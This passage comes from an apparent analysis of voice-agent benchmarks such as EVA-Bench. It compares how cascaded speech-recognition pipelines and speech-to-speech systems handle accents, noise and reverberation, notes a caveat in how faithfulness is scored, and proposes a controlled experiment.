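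The recogniser is only part of the explanation. Two of the pipelines use the same recogniser, Nova-3, but on clean audio the one with GPT-5.4 completed 61% of the tasks and the one with a smaller version of GPT-5.4 completed 47%. Robustness also varied widely among the pipelines, and the two most robust ones lost points mainly on measures of the caller's experience, much like the speech-to-speech systems. Three speech-to-speech systems from two companies are too few to credit the architecture itself, because those companies may have trained on more accented and noisy speech.

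EVA-Bench's faithfulness score, which checks whether the agent acts on what it was told, would give a misleading comparison between pipelines and other systems. For pipelines, the judge compares the agent's actions with the transcript that the language model received, so the language model isn't penalised for following a wrong transcript. For the other systems, the judge uses what the caller meant to say. Task completion is scored the same way for both designs, so it is a safer basis for comparing them.

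Current evidence best supports the claim that recent speech-to-speech systems lose less accuracy than pipelines under a French accent and café noise. Neither benchmark shows whether this also holds for reverberation, distance or noise gaps in 2026 models. A cleaner comparison would use the same language model in both designs. EVA-Bench comes close because it tests Gemini 3 Flash both in a pipeline, where the model reads a transcript, and in a hybrid, where it receives the audio. On clean audio, the pipeline completed 74% of the tasks and the hybrid 67%, with margins of about 4 points each, but they ran on different platforms. Running both versions on one platform at several reverberation times, with a third version that reads the caller's exact words, would show how much accuracy each design loses to reverberation.
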